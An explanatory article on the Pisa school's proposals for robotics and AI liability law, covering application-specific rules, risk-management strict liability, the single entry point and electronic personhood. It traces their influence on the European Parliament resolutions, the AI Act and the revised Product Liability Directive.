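# The Pisa approach to robotics and AI regulation: its influence on EU law and its critics

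## What did the Pisa lawyers propose?

The Pisa approach is a pair of linked proposals about how European law should treat robots and artificial intelligence. A group of lawyers who specialise in private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a public university in Pisa, has developed them since 2012. The first proposal is that legislators should write separate rules for each class of technology (drones, driverless cars, diagnostic software) instead of one law for all AI. The second concerns civil liability, the part of private law that decides who compensates the victim of an accident. The group argues that the party best placed to manage a risk should pay, whether or not it did anything wrong.

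The lawyers work at DIRPOLIS, the university's Institute of Law, Politics and Development. Their first large project was RoboLaw, which the EU funded through its Seventh Framework Programme for research. Erica Palmerini, a professor of private law, coordinated it from Pisa. According to RoboLaw's *Final Report Summary*, the researchers wanted to know whether existing law could deal with robotics, and they compared how several legal systems, including those of Italy, Germany, Japan and China, would handle the same cases. They studied prostheses, brain-computer interfaces, cars and care robots, and drew some of their case studies from Sant'Anna's own laboratories. The project's final product was the 2014 *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, which nineteen people wrote for European policy makers.

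One of the nineteen was Andrea Bertolini, then a postdoctoral researcher with a Pisa doctorate and a master's degree from Yale. He and Palmerini wrote "Regulating Robotics: a Challenge for Europe" for a workshop that the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee held in September 2014. The paper appears in the workshop volume, *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (2014), by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues. By 2020 Bertolini was an assistant professor at Sant'Anna and director of EURA, a European centre of excellence on the regulation of robotics and AI. He wrote a long study at the same committee's request that year and a second study in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini 2020) contains the fullest statement of both proposals.

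### The liability rules they started from

Suppose a cyclist knocks down a pedestrian. In every EU country the pedestrian can claim compensation by proving that the cyclist rode carelessly and that the carelessness caused the injury. If the cyclist rode with proper care, the pedestrian bears the loss. Lawyers call this fault-based liability. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even without having been careless, because the harm came from an activity or a thing for which the law holds them responsible. Operators of nuclear plants are the standard example. A strictly liable defendant may still have some defences, but absolute liability, which Bertolini sometimes recommends, allows almost none.

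The EU has had its own form of strict liability for goods since 1985, when it adopted the Product Liability Directive. The directive, which a revised directive adopted in 2024 replaces, makes producers pay for damage that defective products cause. The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect in all the circumstances. Scholars distinguish manufacturing defects, which affect one item in a good batch, from design defects, which affect every item, and information defects, where the producer failed to warn. The producer can still escape liability through the development-risk defence, by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. Member states may disallow that defence.

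Bertolini thinks the directive is much less strict than it looks. To decide what safety people may reasonably expect from a design, a court has to judge the producer's choices, which is close to asking whether the producer was careless. The development-risk defence moves further towards a fault test, since it excuses a producer who kept up with the science and so did nothing blameworthy. The 1985 text also leaves gaps in coverage: it does not clearly treat software as a product, does not cover services or damage to the defective product itself, and excludes property losses under 500 euros.

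The European Commission evaluated the directive in 2018 and found it fit for purpose. The study behind that evaluation took the small number of court cases as a sign that parties were settling, but Bertolini concludes from the same data that ordinary victims with modest losses do not sue. The cases are concentrated in raw materials, where he suspects that businesses were mostly suing each other, and pharmaceuticals, where injuries are serious enough to justify an expensive lawsuit. Very few involve everyday consumer goods. In around a fifth of the cases where claimants relied on the directive, courts awarded compensation on another legal ground, usually contract.

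The low number of court cases could reflect either good settlements or discouraged victims, and Bertolini has no count of the injuries for which nobody claimed. His argument about cost is stronger. If a faulty sensor makes an automated car dent the bumper of the car in front, an expert who can trace the dent to the sensor will charge more than the repair costs. He expects claims of that size to multiply as machines take over tasks where a person used to be the obvious one to blame.

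### One class of application at a time

The argument for the application-specific approach starts from the claim that AI systems have no technical trait in common. Researchers agree on little beyond the idea that an intelligent system pursues goals in an environment, and since both the goals and the environments vary without limit, so do the systems. Bertolini compares a driverless car, a smart toothbrush, a robot companion and a program for medical diagnosis, and asks what a statute could usefully say about all of them. People also tend to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes ordinary, so the subject of a law about AI would keep changing as old techniques dropped out and new ones came in.

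The same algorithm can be harmless in one use and alarming in another. Facial recognition raises few worries when it unlocks a phone but many when it is used for mass surveillance. Even a perfect technical definition would therefore identify the wrong target for regulation. Bertolini and Palmerini had already argued in the volume by Heusel and colleagues that the decision to regulate should depend more on an application's effect on society and fundamental rights than on its ability to learn or act autonomously.

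Bertolini also argues from legal tradition. European countries already divide liability by sector. A surgeon's mistake, a road accident, a dog bite and a leak from a nuclear plant all fall under different rules, and nobody proposes to merge them. If doctors and drivers both start using AI, he argues, those who want to bring medicine and traffic under a common regime must show why that fact alone justifies it.

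He concludes from these premises that a general AI law would cover both too much and too little. It would apply to the toothbrush, which the European legislator does not need to address, and miss techniques not yet invented. It would also unintentionally bring whole fields of national law under EU competence as AI spread into them.

The claim about technical unity supports the argument less than its prominence suggests, because the law works well enough with categories that have no technical unity. "Product" in the 1985 directive, for example, covers food, hairdryers and medicines. Bertolini sees the difficulty and replies that the directive applies to everything on paper but to only a few kinds of dispute in court. His reply depends heavily on the litigation data and on his reading of them. He would keep a reformed Product Liability Directive as a general rule for whatever no special law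 covers, and would add special laws on top.

The position also hardened over time. In 2014, writing in the volume by Heusel and colleagues, Palmerini allowed for EU instruments covering either single applications or "clusters of themes, like liability for damages that concern multiple technologies". By 2020 Bertolini was rejecting a single regime for all AI, even one limited to liability.

In place of a general law he offers a method with three steps:

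1. Define a class of applications that is uniform enough to share technical features and legal problems. Drones and driverless cars both move through public space with some autonomy, but they have different accidents, different users and different business models, so they belong in separate classes.
2. Assess the EU and national law that already applies to the class. Whom does it encourage to do what, and where does it leave victims without compensation or put people off a useful technology?
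3. Propose reform only where that law fails.

Legislators would start with technologies that are new, likely to have a large impact and likely to spread, a test Bertolini takes from RoboLaw. An agency or expert group could watch for such technologies. Where reform is necessary, he prefers EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state, to directives, which each state must turn into national law and which can leave national rules different. The 1985 directive, for example, let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, and Germany set a cap of 85 million euros while France set none.

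### Who should pay

Bertolini would base the reform on a risk-management approach. Liability would fall, regardless of fault, on the party best able to identify a risk, control and reduce it, and manage what remains by spreading the cost, usually through insurance.

This reflects Bertolini's view that liability law should concentrate on compensating victims. Textbooks give it a second main purpose, deterring careless behaviour, but he argues that a company's reputation and detailed product-safety rules usually do more to make products safe than the threat of a lawsuit does (other scholars dispute the evidence for this). RoboLaw's researchers had been more cautious, reporting that heavy liability might make robots safer and more acceptable to the public but might also slow their development, and that legislators had to strike a balance. In 2020 Bertolini answered that reliable compensation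 helps innovation, because people buy new technology more readily when they know that someone will pay if it hurts them.

When many firms contribute to one product, a victim may struggle to get compensation because they cannot prove which firm caused the harm. Lawyers call this problem alternative causation. The Pisa lawyers therefore proposed a single entry point, meaning that the law would name one party in advance and the victim would sue that party for the whole loss. The party who pays could then take recourse, which means suing whoever was actually responsible, or could agree beforehand with its suppliers, by contract, on who would bear the loss. It could also raise its prices a little, so that all the users of the technology share the cost of the accidents.

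Bertolini wants the law to name one narrowly defined party. If a statute used a broad term that covered the owner, the producer and the service provider, the victim would again have to guess whom to sue. Each would also have to insure against the same accident, which would raise the product's price for no benefit.

Bertolini's favourite precedent is EU consumer law. A buyer whose new phone does not work takes it back to the shop, which then settles with the manufacturer. The comparison supports a single entry point, but it is less helpful for the idea that liability should follow control, since, as he observes, the seller usually has no direct control over the quality of the goods. The shop is a suitable entry point because the customer can find it. The party that is easy to find will often be the one in control, but not always, and the method has no rule for choosing between them when they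 differ.

Insurance would not always work, because a new technology may have no accident statistics to calculate a premium from, and a duty to insure could then keep the product off the market. In such cases Bertolini suggests a compensation fund, financed by producers, users or taxpayers, that pays victims automatically. The fund would typically be combined with a cap on damages. Each class of application should have its own cap, because a sum that is ample for a small recreational drone could be far too low for a driverless car.

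### The pedestrian on the zebra crossing

Bertolini illustrates the problem with a pedestrian whom a partly automated car hits on a zebra crossing. She might have a claim against any of six parties:

- the owner of the car
- the driver, who may be someone else
- the car's producer
- the internet provider that connects the car to a "smart" road
- the company that runs the road's infrastructure
- the mobility company, if the driver was using the car through such a service

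The cause may have been an error in the car's system, the driver's bad decision to use an automated function, a lost connection or a failure of the road equipment. Bertolini only lists the defendants and says that she may give up, but he describes the rules in enough detail to work out how her claim would fare under each regime.

Under fault rules she must choose a defendant, show what that defendant did carelessly, and show that this caused the collision. The driver is the natural target, and may have switched on the automated mode where it was unsuitable or been slow to take back control. But if the connection dropped and the driver reacted as well as anyone could, the claim fails and she must start again with another defendant. She could avoid guessing by suing all six at once, but that would make the lawsuit far more expensive.

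Under the 1985 directive, she can sue the producer without proving carelessness. She can easily prove her injury, but the defect is harder to prove, because the sensor that missed her may have been faulty or may not have received the data it needed from the network. The directive does not cover services, so she cannot use it against the network provider. If she proves that the sensor was faulty, the producer can reply that the car was designed to hand control back to the driver when a sensor failed, and that the driver's reaction caused the accident. If she overcomes that defence too, the producer may still argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw when the car went on sale.

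With a single entry point, she would have to prove little more than that this car hit her and what the injury cost her. The party named in the statute would pay, and companies with their own engineers and lawyers would argue later about any problems with sensors, software and networks.

The contrast makes the proposal look a little better than it should. As Bertolini reports in his chapter on automated driving, EU law already requires vehicle owners to carry insurance that covers injured pedestrians, and it lets victims claim directly from the insurer. Under a German law of 2017, a driver who fails to supervise a highly automated car is liable, and if the driver was not at fault, the owner pays. A pedestrian in Germany therefore already has something close to a single entry point. Bertolini replies that national traffic rules range from fault-based to strict, and that compulsory insurance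 does not settle which party bears which risk. This is a good argument for common European rules and for clarity about how risk is divided between owners and producers, but it is weaker support for the claim that pedestrians everywhere go without compensation.

### Four verdicts

Bertolini applied the method to four classes of technology and found that existing law worked best for industrial robots. He looked at factory robots that work beside people, mobile factory robots and exoskeletons worn by factory workers. An injured worker gets compensation from the employer or through social insurance, even if a colleague or the worker's own mistake caused the accident. The employer can then pursue the manufacturer or installer as one professional against another, with a contract and technical staff. The employer is already the single entry point for claims, and Bertolini recommends no change.

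He argues that automated driving needs a new EU law. National traffic law and product liability overlap whenever a human and a system share the driving, and countries have begun to legislate separately, Germany in 2017 and Britain in 2018. He rejects doing nothing, because national laws would drift apart, and reforming the Product Liability Directive, because he thinks it would take too long. He proposes a special statute that would make one party strictly liable, "either the producer or the owner". He says that a choice between them is necessary and could influence whether the market ends up with cars that have no human driver or cars in which automation is optional, but he does not choose. This is a notable gap, because the approach depends on naming one party in advance and automated driving is its best-known case.

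His medical example is a doctor who uses a diagnostic program that is right 95 per cent of the time. If the doctor follows it and it is wrong, the patient will sue the doctor or the hospital, who may get nothing back from the producer because an error within a disclosed margin is probably not a defect. If the doctor overrides the program and is wrong, the patient will say that the doctor ignored the best available advice. Bertolini expects doctors to protect themselves by ordering needless tests or deferring to the machine, which is known as defensive medicine. He would shield them and hold either the hospital or the program's producer or provider liable regardless of fault, though he again leaves the final choice open.

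Drones fall in between. Most of the countries he surveyed already held someone strictly liable, usually the operator (the person or firm that runs the flights) and in some places the owner. Ireland, the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom still made liability depend on fault. He favours strict liability for the operator across the EU but does not consider it urgent.

The liable party therefore differs across the four classes: the employer, the producer or owner, the hospital or the program's supplier, and the drone operator. This is the study's best evidence for going class by class, since finding the same party liable every time would support one general rule. A critic could answer that all four results apply a single principle, liability for whoever can best manage the risk, and that a general statute could state the principle and leave the details to others. Bertolini grants that general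 proposals share this principle, but objects that a victim needs to know before going to court which party is liable under it.

### Electronic personhood

The most controversial and most easily misunderstood idea to come out of Pisa is legal personhood for robots. In 2014 Bertolini and Palmerini suggested, in the volume by Heusel and colleagues, that the best liability rule for personal robots, including those that care for people at home, might involve recognising the machine as a legal person, "like for a corporation". In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", and a public dispute about robot rights followed.

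Bertolini separates two meanings of the phrase. The first is that a machine deserves rights or duties because of its own qualities, such as intelligence, autonomy or the ability to learn. He rejects this outright. He argues that machines are products, that a person who designed, used or modified the machine can always answer for what it does, and that punishing a robot would only cost its owner money. If engineers could ever build a machine that truly chose its own goals, he would ban it.

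Electronic personhood can also mean legal personality of the kind a company has, which does not depend on the machine's nature. Nobody believes that a company thinks or feels, but the law treats it as a person because this is convenient: outsiders deal with a single body, the company's assets stay separate from its shareholders', and a public register shows who stands behind it. Bertolini argues that some AI systems could be treated the same way. He imagines a program that advises many clients over the internet. One firm wrote it, others train it on request, and it keeps changing as it runs. An injured client could hardly work out whom to sue. If the program were a registered legal entity with minimum capital and insurance, the client would sue the entity, and the firms behind it would share the profits and losses according to their stakes. Electronic personhood of this kind is another way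 to create a single entry point.

RoboLaw's researchers had found that none of the legal systems they compared gave robots legal personality. They thought registration would be easy to arrange, but they listed two harder problems: how a robot could own property and who would represent it in court. The company model partly solves both, since the contributing firms would put in the capital and could appoint a representative.

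An expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 saw no need for legal personhood, because existing people and companies could bear the liability. Bertolini largely agrees about present technology. He writes that other legal tools are preferable for most if not all existing applications, and that personhood would be the wrong answer for driverless cars. His examples had also changed, from personal robots in 2014 to advisory software and high-speed trading programs. But he objects to ruling out personhood for all technologies and all time. Firms could set up an ordinary company together instead, but he replies that they might not want to. A chip maker has little reason to share profits and liabilities with a software developer, and a statute could oblige them both to join.

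## How far did the European Parliament adopt their proposals in 2017 and 2020?

The Pisa lawyers had good access to the European Parliament. Its Legal Affairs Committee heard Bertolini in 2014 and 2016 and commissioned his 2020 study. This access doesn't prove influence, because a committee can ignore an expert's advice or adopt an idea that several other experts also recommended. Evidence of influence would be Parliament citing Pisa work, using wording that first appeared in a Pisa text, or adopting an idea that its other advisers had not offered. Shared wording can mislead, however, because legislators can borrow a sentence without adopting the proposal behind it.

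The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and AI on 20 January 2015. Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, led the group and became rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and steers it to a vote. Parliament passed the resulting resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The resolution was not binding. Only the Commission can propose legislation of this kind, so Parliament used its power under the EU treaties to ask for a proposal.

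The Pisa group claims some credit for the creation of the working group. According to the Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School's *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016), Bertolini's appearance in September 2014 triggered the debate that led to it. The timing is consistent with this, since the two events were only four months apart. But the claim comes from the website of Bertolini's own summer school. The committee's account, in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, mentions only that robotics raised legal and ethical questions within its remit.

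### A borrowed sentence

The best evidence of Pisa influence is paragraph 55 of the resolution. It describes a "risk management approach" that focuses on whoever "is able, under certain circumstances, to minimise risks" and cope with the remaining harm, rather than on the person "who acted negligently". *From RoboLaw Project to the New European Regulation*, a 2016 university news item in Sant'Anna Magazine, describes Bertolini's proposal in almost the same words. Both texts put "who acted negligently" in quotation marks, although Parliament does not name a source for the phrase.

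The dates suggest that the parliamentary text borrowed from the university's news item, rather than the press office copying from Parliament. The news item is dated 20 April 2016, and the parliamentary drafts are later. Delvaux (2016), in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, her draft report of 31 May, proposed strict liability "as a rule" and offered no risk-management alternative. She then added the sentence as an amendment to her own draft, according to *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, a page on Parltrack, a website that archives parliamentary records. The committee's first volume of amendments is dated 26 October 2016. Her amendment also uses the spelling "minimize", as the university's item does, which the adopted text changes to "minimise".

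The date of the news item is not certain. The page is dated 20 April but links to a video of a hearing held on 21 April, so somebody must have edited it later. The text was probably written before the amendment, however, because it describes the committee's assessment of the proposal as still to come. Pisa researchers were also using the vocabulary earlier. *On Robots and Insurance* (Bertolini, Salvini and colleagues, 2016), which a journal accepted that February, gave an overview of "risk management of robotic applications". Bertolini may have supplied one summary to both the university and the committee, but the words would still be his.

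Delvaux had opportunities to hear these ideas. She was writing her report when Bertolini spoke at the April hearing. The Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School also announced that she would attend its opening in Pisa in July, between the draft and the amendments.

Parliament adopted the sentence without the proposal behind it. In paragraph 53 it asks the Commission to decide whether "the strict liability or the risk management approach should be applied", treating them as alternatives. For Bertolini, writing in 2020, risk management works through strict liability. Risk management determines who pays and strict liability determines what the victim must prove, so a legislator who chooses between them leaves one of these questions unanswered. The real alternative to his approach is fault-based liability.

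Delvaux's first draft had been closer to Pisa in substance but used less of its language. She had made strict liability the rule and suggested basing it on "who is best placed to insure". Parliament kept neither. Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows that Kallas, then an Estonian liberal MEP, wanted to delete the strict-liability paragraph. Delvaux's own amendment replaced it with the open choice that Parliament adopted. The order of the texts suggests that an idea Bertolini had meant as a way of getting victims paid may have helped Parliament retreat from strict liability, though nobody involved gave it as a reason.

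Bertolini did not object at the time to Parliament presenting risk management as an alternative to strict liability. In Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017), he cited paragraphs 53 and 55 in support of a risk-management approach "based on absolute liability rules", without mentioning the contrast. According to the National Law Review, the Commission responded in May 2017 that it would look at liability regimes based on risk management, among other options.

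### Separate robots, one directive

The resolution looks more like the application-specific approach. It has separate passages on autonomous vehicles, drones, care robots, medical robots, and human repair and enhancement, and the committee wrote in its report that each should have "individual rules". RoboLaw had studied most of the same types, but almost anyone listing the robots likely to concern legislators in 2016 would have produced a similar list.

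A more specific overlap concerns surgeons who use robots. In the volume by Heusel and colleagues, Bertolini and Palmerini had suggested common European qualifications for professionals who use robots, with surgeons as their example. In paragraph 33, Parliament calls for minimum professional requirements for surgeons who operate with robots. The proposal was already in Delvaux's draft and may well have come from Pisa, though hospitals and surgeons had their own reasons to want such rules.

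The separate passages deal with how quickly a driver can take back control, how to track drones, how much human contact patients need, and who should hold the source code of a prosthesis if its maker stops supporting it. They contain almost nothing about who pays after an accident. For liability, Parliament asked for a single directive on robotics, whereas Bertolini wanted a separate law for each class and preferred regulations to directives.

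Parliament also asked the Commission to study several ways of paying victims:

- compulsory insurance, taken out by producers or owners
- a compensation fund, either one for all autonomous robots or one for each category
- limited liability for those who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance
- a public register linking each robot to its fund

These are compatible with the Pisa approach, and the 2014 paper had discussed no-fault funds and caps on liability. But Parliament gave motor insurance as its model, and European countries had combined compulsory motor insurance with guarantee funds for decades, so the idea need not have come from Pisa. The closest Parliament came to class-by-class liability was to limit compulsory insurance to cases "where relevant and necessary for specific categories of robots", and that qualification follows an amendment by Kallas.

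Bertolini may have had more effect on the call for a European robotics agency. EACCNY's *Rise of the robots*, which reproduces Parliament's news report of the April 2016 hearing, quotes him asking for such an agency to develop technical standards. Five weeks later, Delvaux's draft called for an agency with a wider role, advising governments and monitoring the whole field. The idea was already circulating, as the American law professor Ryan Calo had proposed a federal robotics commission in 2014. Parliament softened Delvaux's call to a request that the Commission consider an agency, and the Commission declined.

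### Did the resolution rest on RoboLaw?

In a 2017 article in the National Law Review, the law firm Covington & Burling made a much stronger claim, that the resolution "is based on a series of reports prepared by the Robolaw project". The article gives no source for this, and its one example is weak.

As its example, the article traces Parliament's definition of a "smart robot" to five features that RoboLaw used to sort robots: autonomy, human-robot interaction, nature, environment and task. Parliament's criteria were autonomy through sensors or data exchange, an optional ability to learn, at least a minor physical body, adaptation to the environment, and the absence of biological life. Both lists include autonomy and environment, and a physical body might count as part of a robot's "nature". But Parliament left out task and human-robot interaction, and RoboLaw's list does not include learning.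 Bertolini thought arguments over whether a robot had to be autonomous or have a body were legally irrelevant, except for sorting robots into classes.

The committee's explanatory statement credits "experts from very diverse backgrounds" for important contributions but names no project. RoboLaw may have been one contributor among several. The speakers at the April 2016 hearing also included Olle Häggström, a professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Niel Bowerman of Oxford University, and a lawyer from a Warsaw firm. The only study Parliament cites in the preamble to its resolution concerns the ethics of cyber-physical systems and was prepared for its own technology assessment panel. The 2017 text does not cite the Pisa group, and the law firm's claim adds little to the evidence of the shared sentence.

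### Electronic persons

Paragraph 59(f) was the most controversial part of the resolution. It listed, as one option for the Commission to study, a legal status under which the most sophisticated robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Delvaux's draft had gone further, proposing "specific rights and obligations" for these robots and a fund that could receive investments, donations and payments for a robot's work. Kallas wanted only an assessment of the advantages and disadvantages. Parliament removed the reference to rights, postponed the idea to "the long run", and added in paragraph 56 that responsibility must for now lie with a human.

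The 2014 Pisa paper is a possible source because it went to the same committee and suggested treating personal robots as legal persons, but it is far from the only one. American legal scholars had debated personhood for artificial intelligence since the early 1990s, and in 1996 the lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a registry that would certify intelligent programs and insure the damage they did. His proposal resembles the register and funds in Parliament's list at least as closely as anything from Pisa does. Delvaux's reasoning also differed from the Pisa account, which treats personhood as a legal device unrelated to a machine's abilities. She argued that the more autonomous robots became, the less one could treat them as simple tools.

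Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the Université d'Artois, opposed the idea before the vote in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study the committee had commissioned on Delvaux's draft. She warned against "a legal personality based on science fiction" and argued that a company can take part in legal life only because human beings act for it. In her view, a robot has no will of its own, so making it a legal person in its own right would mean treating a machine as though it were human.

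In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics, including Nevejans, made a similar case in an open letter to the Commission. They considered three models for the new status. Treating robots as natural persons would give them human rights such as dignity and citizenship. The other two models, the company and the trust of English law, both require people, either to represent and direct the company or to manage the trust. The experts thought that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction and sensational press announcements.

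Bertolini had already defended the clause. The Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School's *Dr. Bertolini presents a position paper* describes his talk, "Robots are Things! (hopefully useful ones)", as clarifying the committee's report. In his Robohub article, he called electronic personhood "purely functional", a tool for registering, insuring and managing certain devices.

The text supports Bertolini only in part. The clause comes last in a list of liability tools, after the funds and the register. But Parliament reserved the status for the most sophisticated robots and tied it to autonomous decisions, so it would depend on the qualities that he considers irrelevant to personhood. He also thought the best candidates were AI systems without a body, but Parliament's definition of a smart robot required a body.

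Bertolini answered the critics better in his 2020 study, though he was defending his own version of legal personality and not Parliament's. He denied that it would give a machine the rights and duties of a human being, "or even of a slave". The experts' point about companies also has less force against his version. A robot that owned assets and was itself liable for harm would have nobody behind it, but the entity he had in mind would consist of the firms that built and ran the system.

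### The 2020 resolution

When Parliament returned to liability, it could also draw on a two-tier scheme that the Commission's expert group on liability had published in November 2019. Operators of technologies that could cause significant harm to the public, such as drones and driverless cars, would be strictly liable. For other technologies, liability would still depend on fault, but courts would ease the victim's burden of proof in some circumstances.

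The group defined the operator as the person who controls the risk of the operation and benefits from it. It distinguished a frontend operator, who decides to use the system, from a backend operator, who keeps defining its features and supporting it. With a driverless car, these might be the owner and the company that runs the software. Strict liability would fall on whichever had more control.

This is close to the Pisa principle that liability should follow the ability to manage a risk, and Bertolini acknowledged that the group's reasoning implied that principle. After 2019, the general principle is therefore poor evidence of Pisa influence on Parliament. A better test is the more specific proposals for separate laws for each class and one defendant named in advance.

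Parliament accepted neither. The German Christian Democrat Axel Voss included a complete text for an EU regulation in his draft report of 4 May, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss 2020). He conceded that sector-specific rules were "preferable" but chose a horizontal law, one that applies across all sectors, to guarantee equal standards throughout the EU. His preamble cited Nevejans's study and the expert group's report, but nothing from Pisa.

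Voss's draft placed liability on the "deployer", the person who decides to use an AI system, controls its risk and benefits from it. Deployers of systems on an official high-risk list would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Other deployers would be liable only if they were at fault, but the law would presume fault unless they proved otherwise. Voss rejected a publicly funded compensation scheme. His draft capped compensation at 10 million euros for death and injury and 2 million euros for damage to property.

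One part of the draft does resemble the single entry point. Voss observed that the deployer would often be "the first visible contact point" for the victim. If there were several deployers, the victim could sue any one of them for the whole loss, and that deployer could then recover a share from the others. But the victim could not tell from the law in advance who counted as a deployer, and Bertolini wanted to remove that uncertainty.

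Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, again only as a request to the Commission. The resolution kept the high-risk list, the compulsory insurance and the rule that each operator is liable for the whole loss, and it dropped electronic personhood. Voss had written that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience", and the adopted text describes legal personality for them as unnecessary.

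Bertolini's study appeared in July, between the draft and the vote, so comparing the draft with the adopted text is a direct check on the study's effect. He objected to a general rule of this kind for three main reasons: it covered all AI, grouped several possible defendants under the term "deployer", and applied a single set of caps to very different technologies.

The scope did not change. Parliament kept the horizontal framework, along with the admission that sector-specific rules would be preferable.

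The definition of the liable party did change, with "deployer" replaced by "operator" and operators divided into frontend and backend. Evelyne Gebhardt, a German social democrat who followed the report for her political group, had proposed that division on 28 May, as Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2014(INL)* shows. This was about two months before Bertolini's study came out, so the change was probably not a response to it. She took the terms from the expert group. The change also went against Bertolini's advice, because it brought more potential defendants within the law when he wanted one narrowly defined party.

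Parliament also changed the caps, lowering them to 2 million euros for death and injury and 1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. They still applied to every high-risk system, and victims of the same accident would have to share the sum. Bertolini had warned in 2014, in the volume by Heusel and colleagues, that a cap set too low would leave victims without full compensation.

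He also objected to sorting AI systems by risk. He argued that there were no data for calculating how likely or severe the harm would be, and that a program for medical diagnosis is not necessarily less dangerous than a driverless car. If only the car were on the high-risk list, an injured pedestrian could claim compensation without proving fault, but the program's operator could defeat a misdiagnosed patient's claim by proving that it had taken proper care. Gebhardt had raised much the same objection in May, arguing that supposedly low-risk systems could also cause severe harm, but Parliament kept the distinction.

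## How much of the approach is in the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive?

Parliament's resolutions of 2017 and 2020 were only requests. In 2024 the EU passed two binding laws that matter for AI accidents. The AI Act sets duties for companies that build or use AI systems, and the revised Product Liability Directive updates the 1985 rules on defective products. Neither law contains the whole Pisa approach, and where they resemble it, other advisers had usually recommended the same thing.

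| Pisa proposal | AI Act | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules for each class of application | Partly: one law for all sectors, with a list of high-risk uses | No: one rule for all products |
| Compensation without proof of fault or defect | No compensation rule | No need to prove fault, but the victim must establish a defect |
| Single entry point | No | No: several companies may be liable |
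| Insurance or compensation fund | No | No duty to insure; states may set up funds |
| Same rules across the EU | Mostly: it applies directly | Mostly: states may rarely depart from it, but each must pass its own law |

### The AI Act

The AI Act applies across sectors and mainly imposes duties that must be met before a system goes on sale and while it is in use. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency about some others and leaves the rest alone. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, document how it works, allow for human oversight and show that it meets the requirements. Companies that use the system must follow the instructions and monitor it. Authorities can fine those who break the rules, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation.

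Defenders of the Act could answer that it is partly application-specific. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or if it has a listed use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. This is closer to the Pisa method than a law that treated all AI alike, and it means that almost none of the Act's duties apply to a smart toothbrush. For cars and drones, the Act leaves nearly all the requirements to existing vehicle and aviation law.

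But the list only determines which systems must meet the requirements, which are broadly the same for all of them. A program that ranks job applicants and one that helps assess asylum claims need the same kinds of documentation, data checks and oversight. Under Bertolini's method, legislators would first have asked where employment law and asylum law fail, and might have written two different statutes or none. The list is also poor evidence of Pisa influence. In a white paper of February 2020, five months before Bertolini's study, the Commission had already proposed sorting AI by sector and intended use, though RoboLaw had been recommending a case-by-case approach since 2014.

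The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, run counter to the Pisa approach. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, Parliament and the Council added these rules to the Commission's proposal, and they regulate models by their capabilities. The Pisa lawyers cared less about what a system could do than about what people used it for. Their method is hard to apply to a model that has no fixed use until another company builds a product on it.

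The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone the high-risk rules. Parliament approved the changes in June, and the Council gave its final approval later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The timetable in December 2026 is:

- since 2 February 2025: bans on certain practices
- since 2 August 2025: duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026
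- since 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules
- since 2 December 2026: the bans that the amendment added
- from 2 December 2027: requirements for the listed high-risk uses
- from 2 August 2028: requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products

One reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards for complying with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The changes did not bring the Act closer to the Pisa approach. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), stresses that the main provisions and the risk-based approach remain.

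### The revised Product Liability Directive

The revised directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which closes a gap that Bertolini criticised in 2020. Januschewsky explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that producers can also be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to provide security updates while they still control the software. When courts judge whether a product is safe enough, they must consider whether it can keep learning after sale and how it interacts with other products. The directive also removes the 500-euro threshold for property damage.

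Two new tools help claimants with evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. Claimants also benefit from presumptions, which the producer can rebut. The court will presume a defect if the producer refuses to disclose evidence, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctions in normal use. It will presume causation if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

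So in the case of the pedestrian on the zebra crossing, a court can make the carmaker hand over its data and may presume what she cannot reasonably prove about the car's software. She must still decide whom to sue and show that a defect was at least likely. The carmaker can still use the development-risk defence.

The revised directive contains little that only Pisa had recommended. A table in Bertolini's 2025 study for Parliament compares what six expert reports, including his own from 2020, had recommended to the EU institutions. He marks his 2020 study as "Not covered" for both of the directive's new tools, disclosure and presumptions. The Commission's experts on product liability had asked for both in 2019, and Parliament's research service did the same in 2020. The Commission's advisers had also wanted software to count as a product. All six reports raised concerns about the development-risk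 defence, but the legislators kept it.

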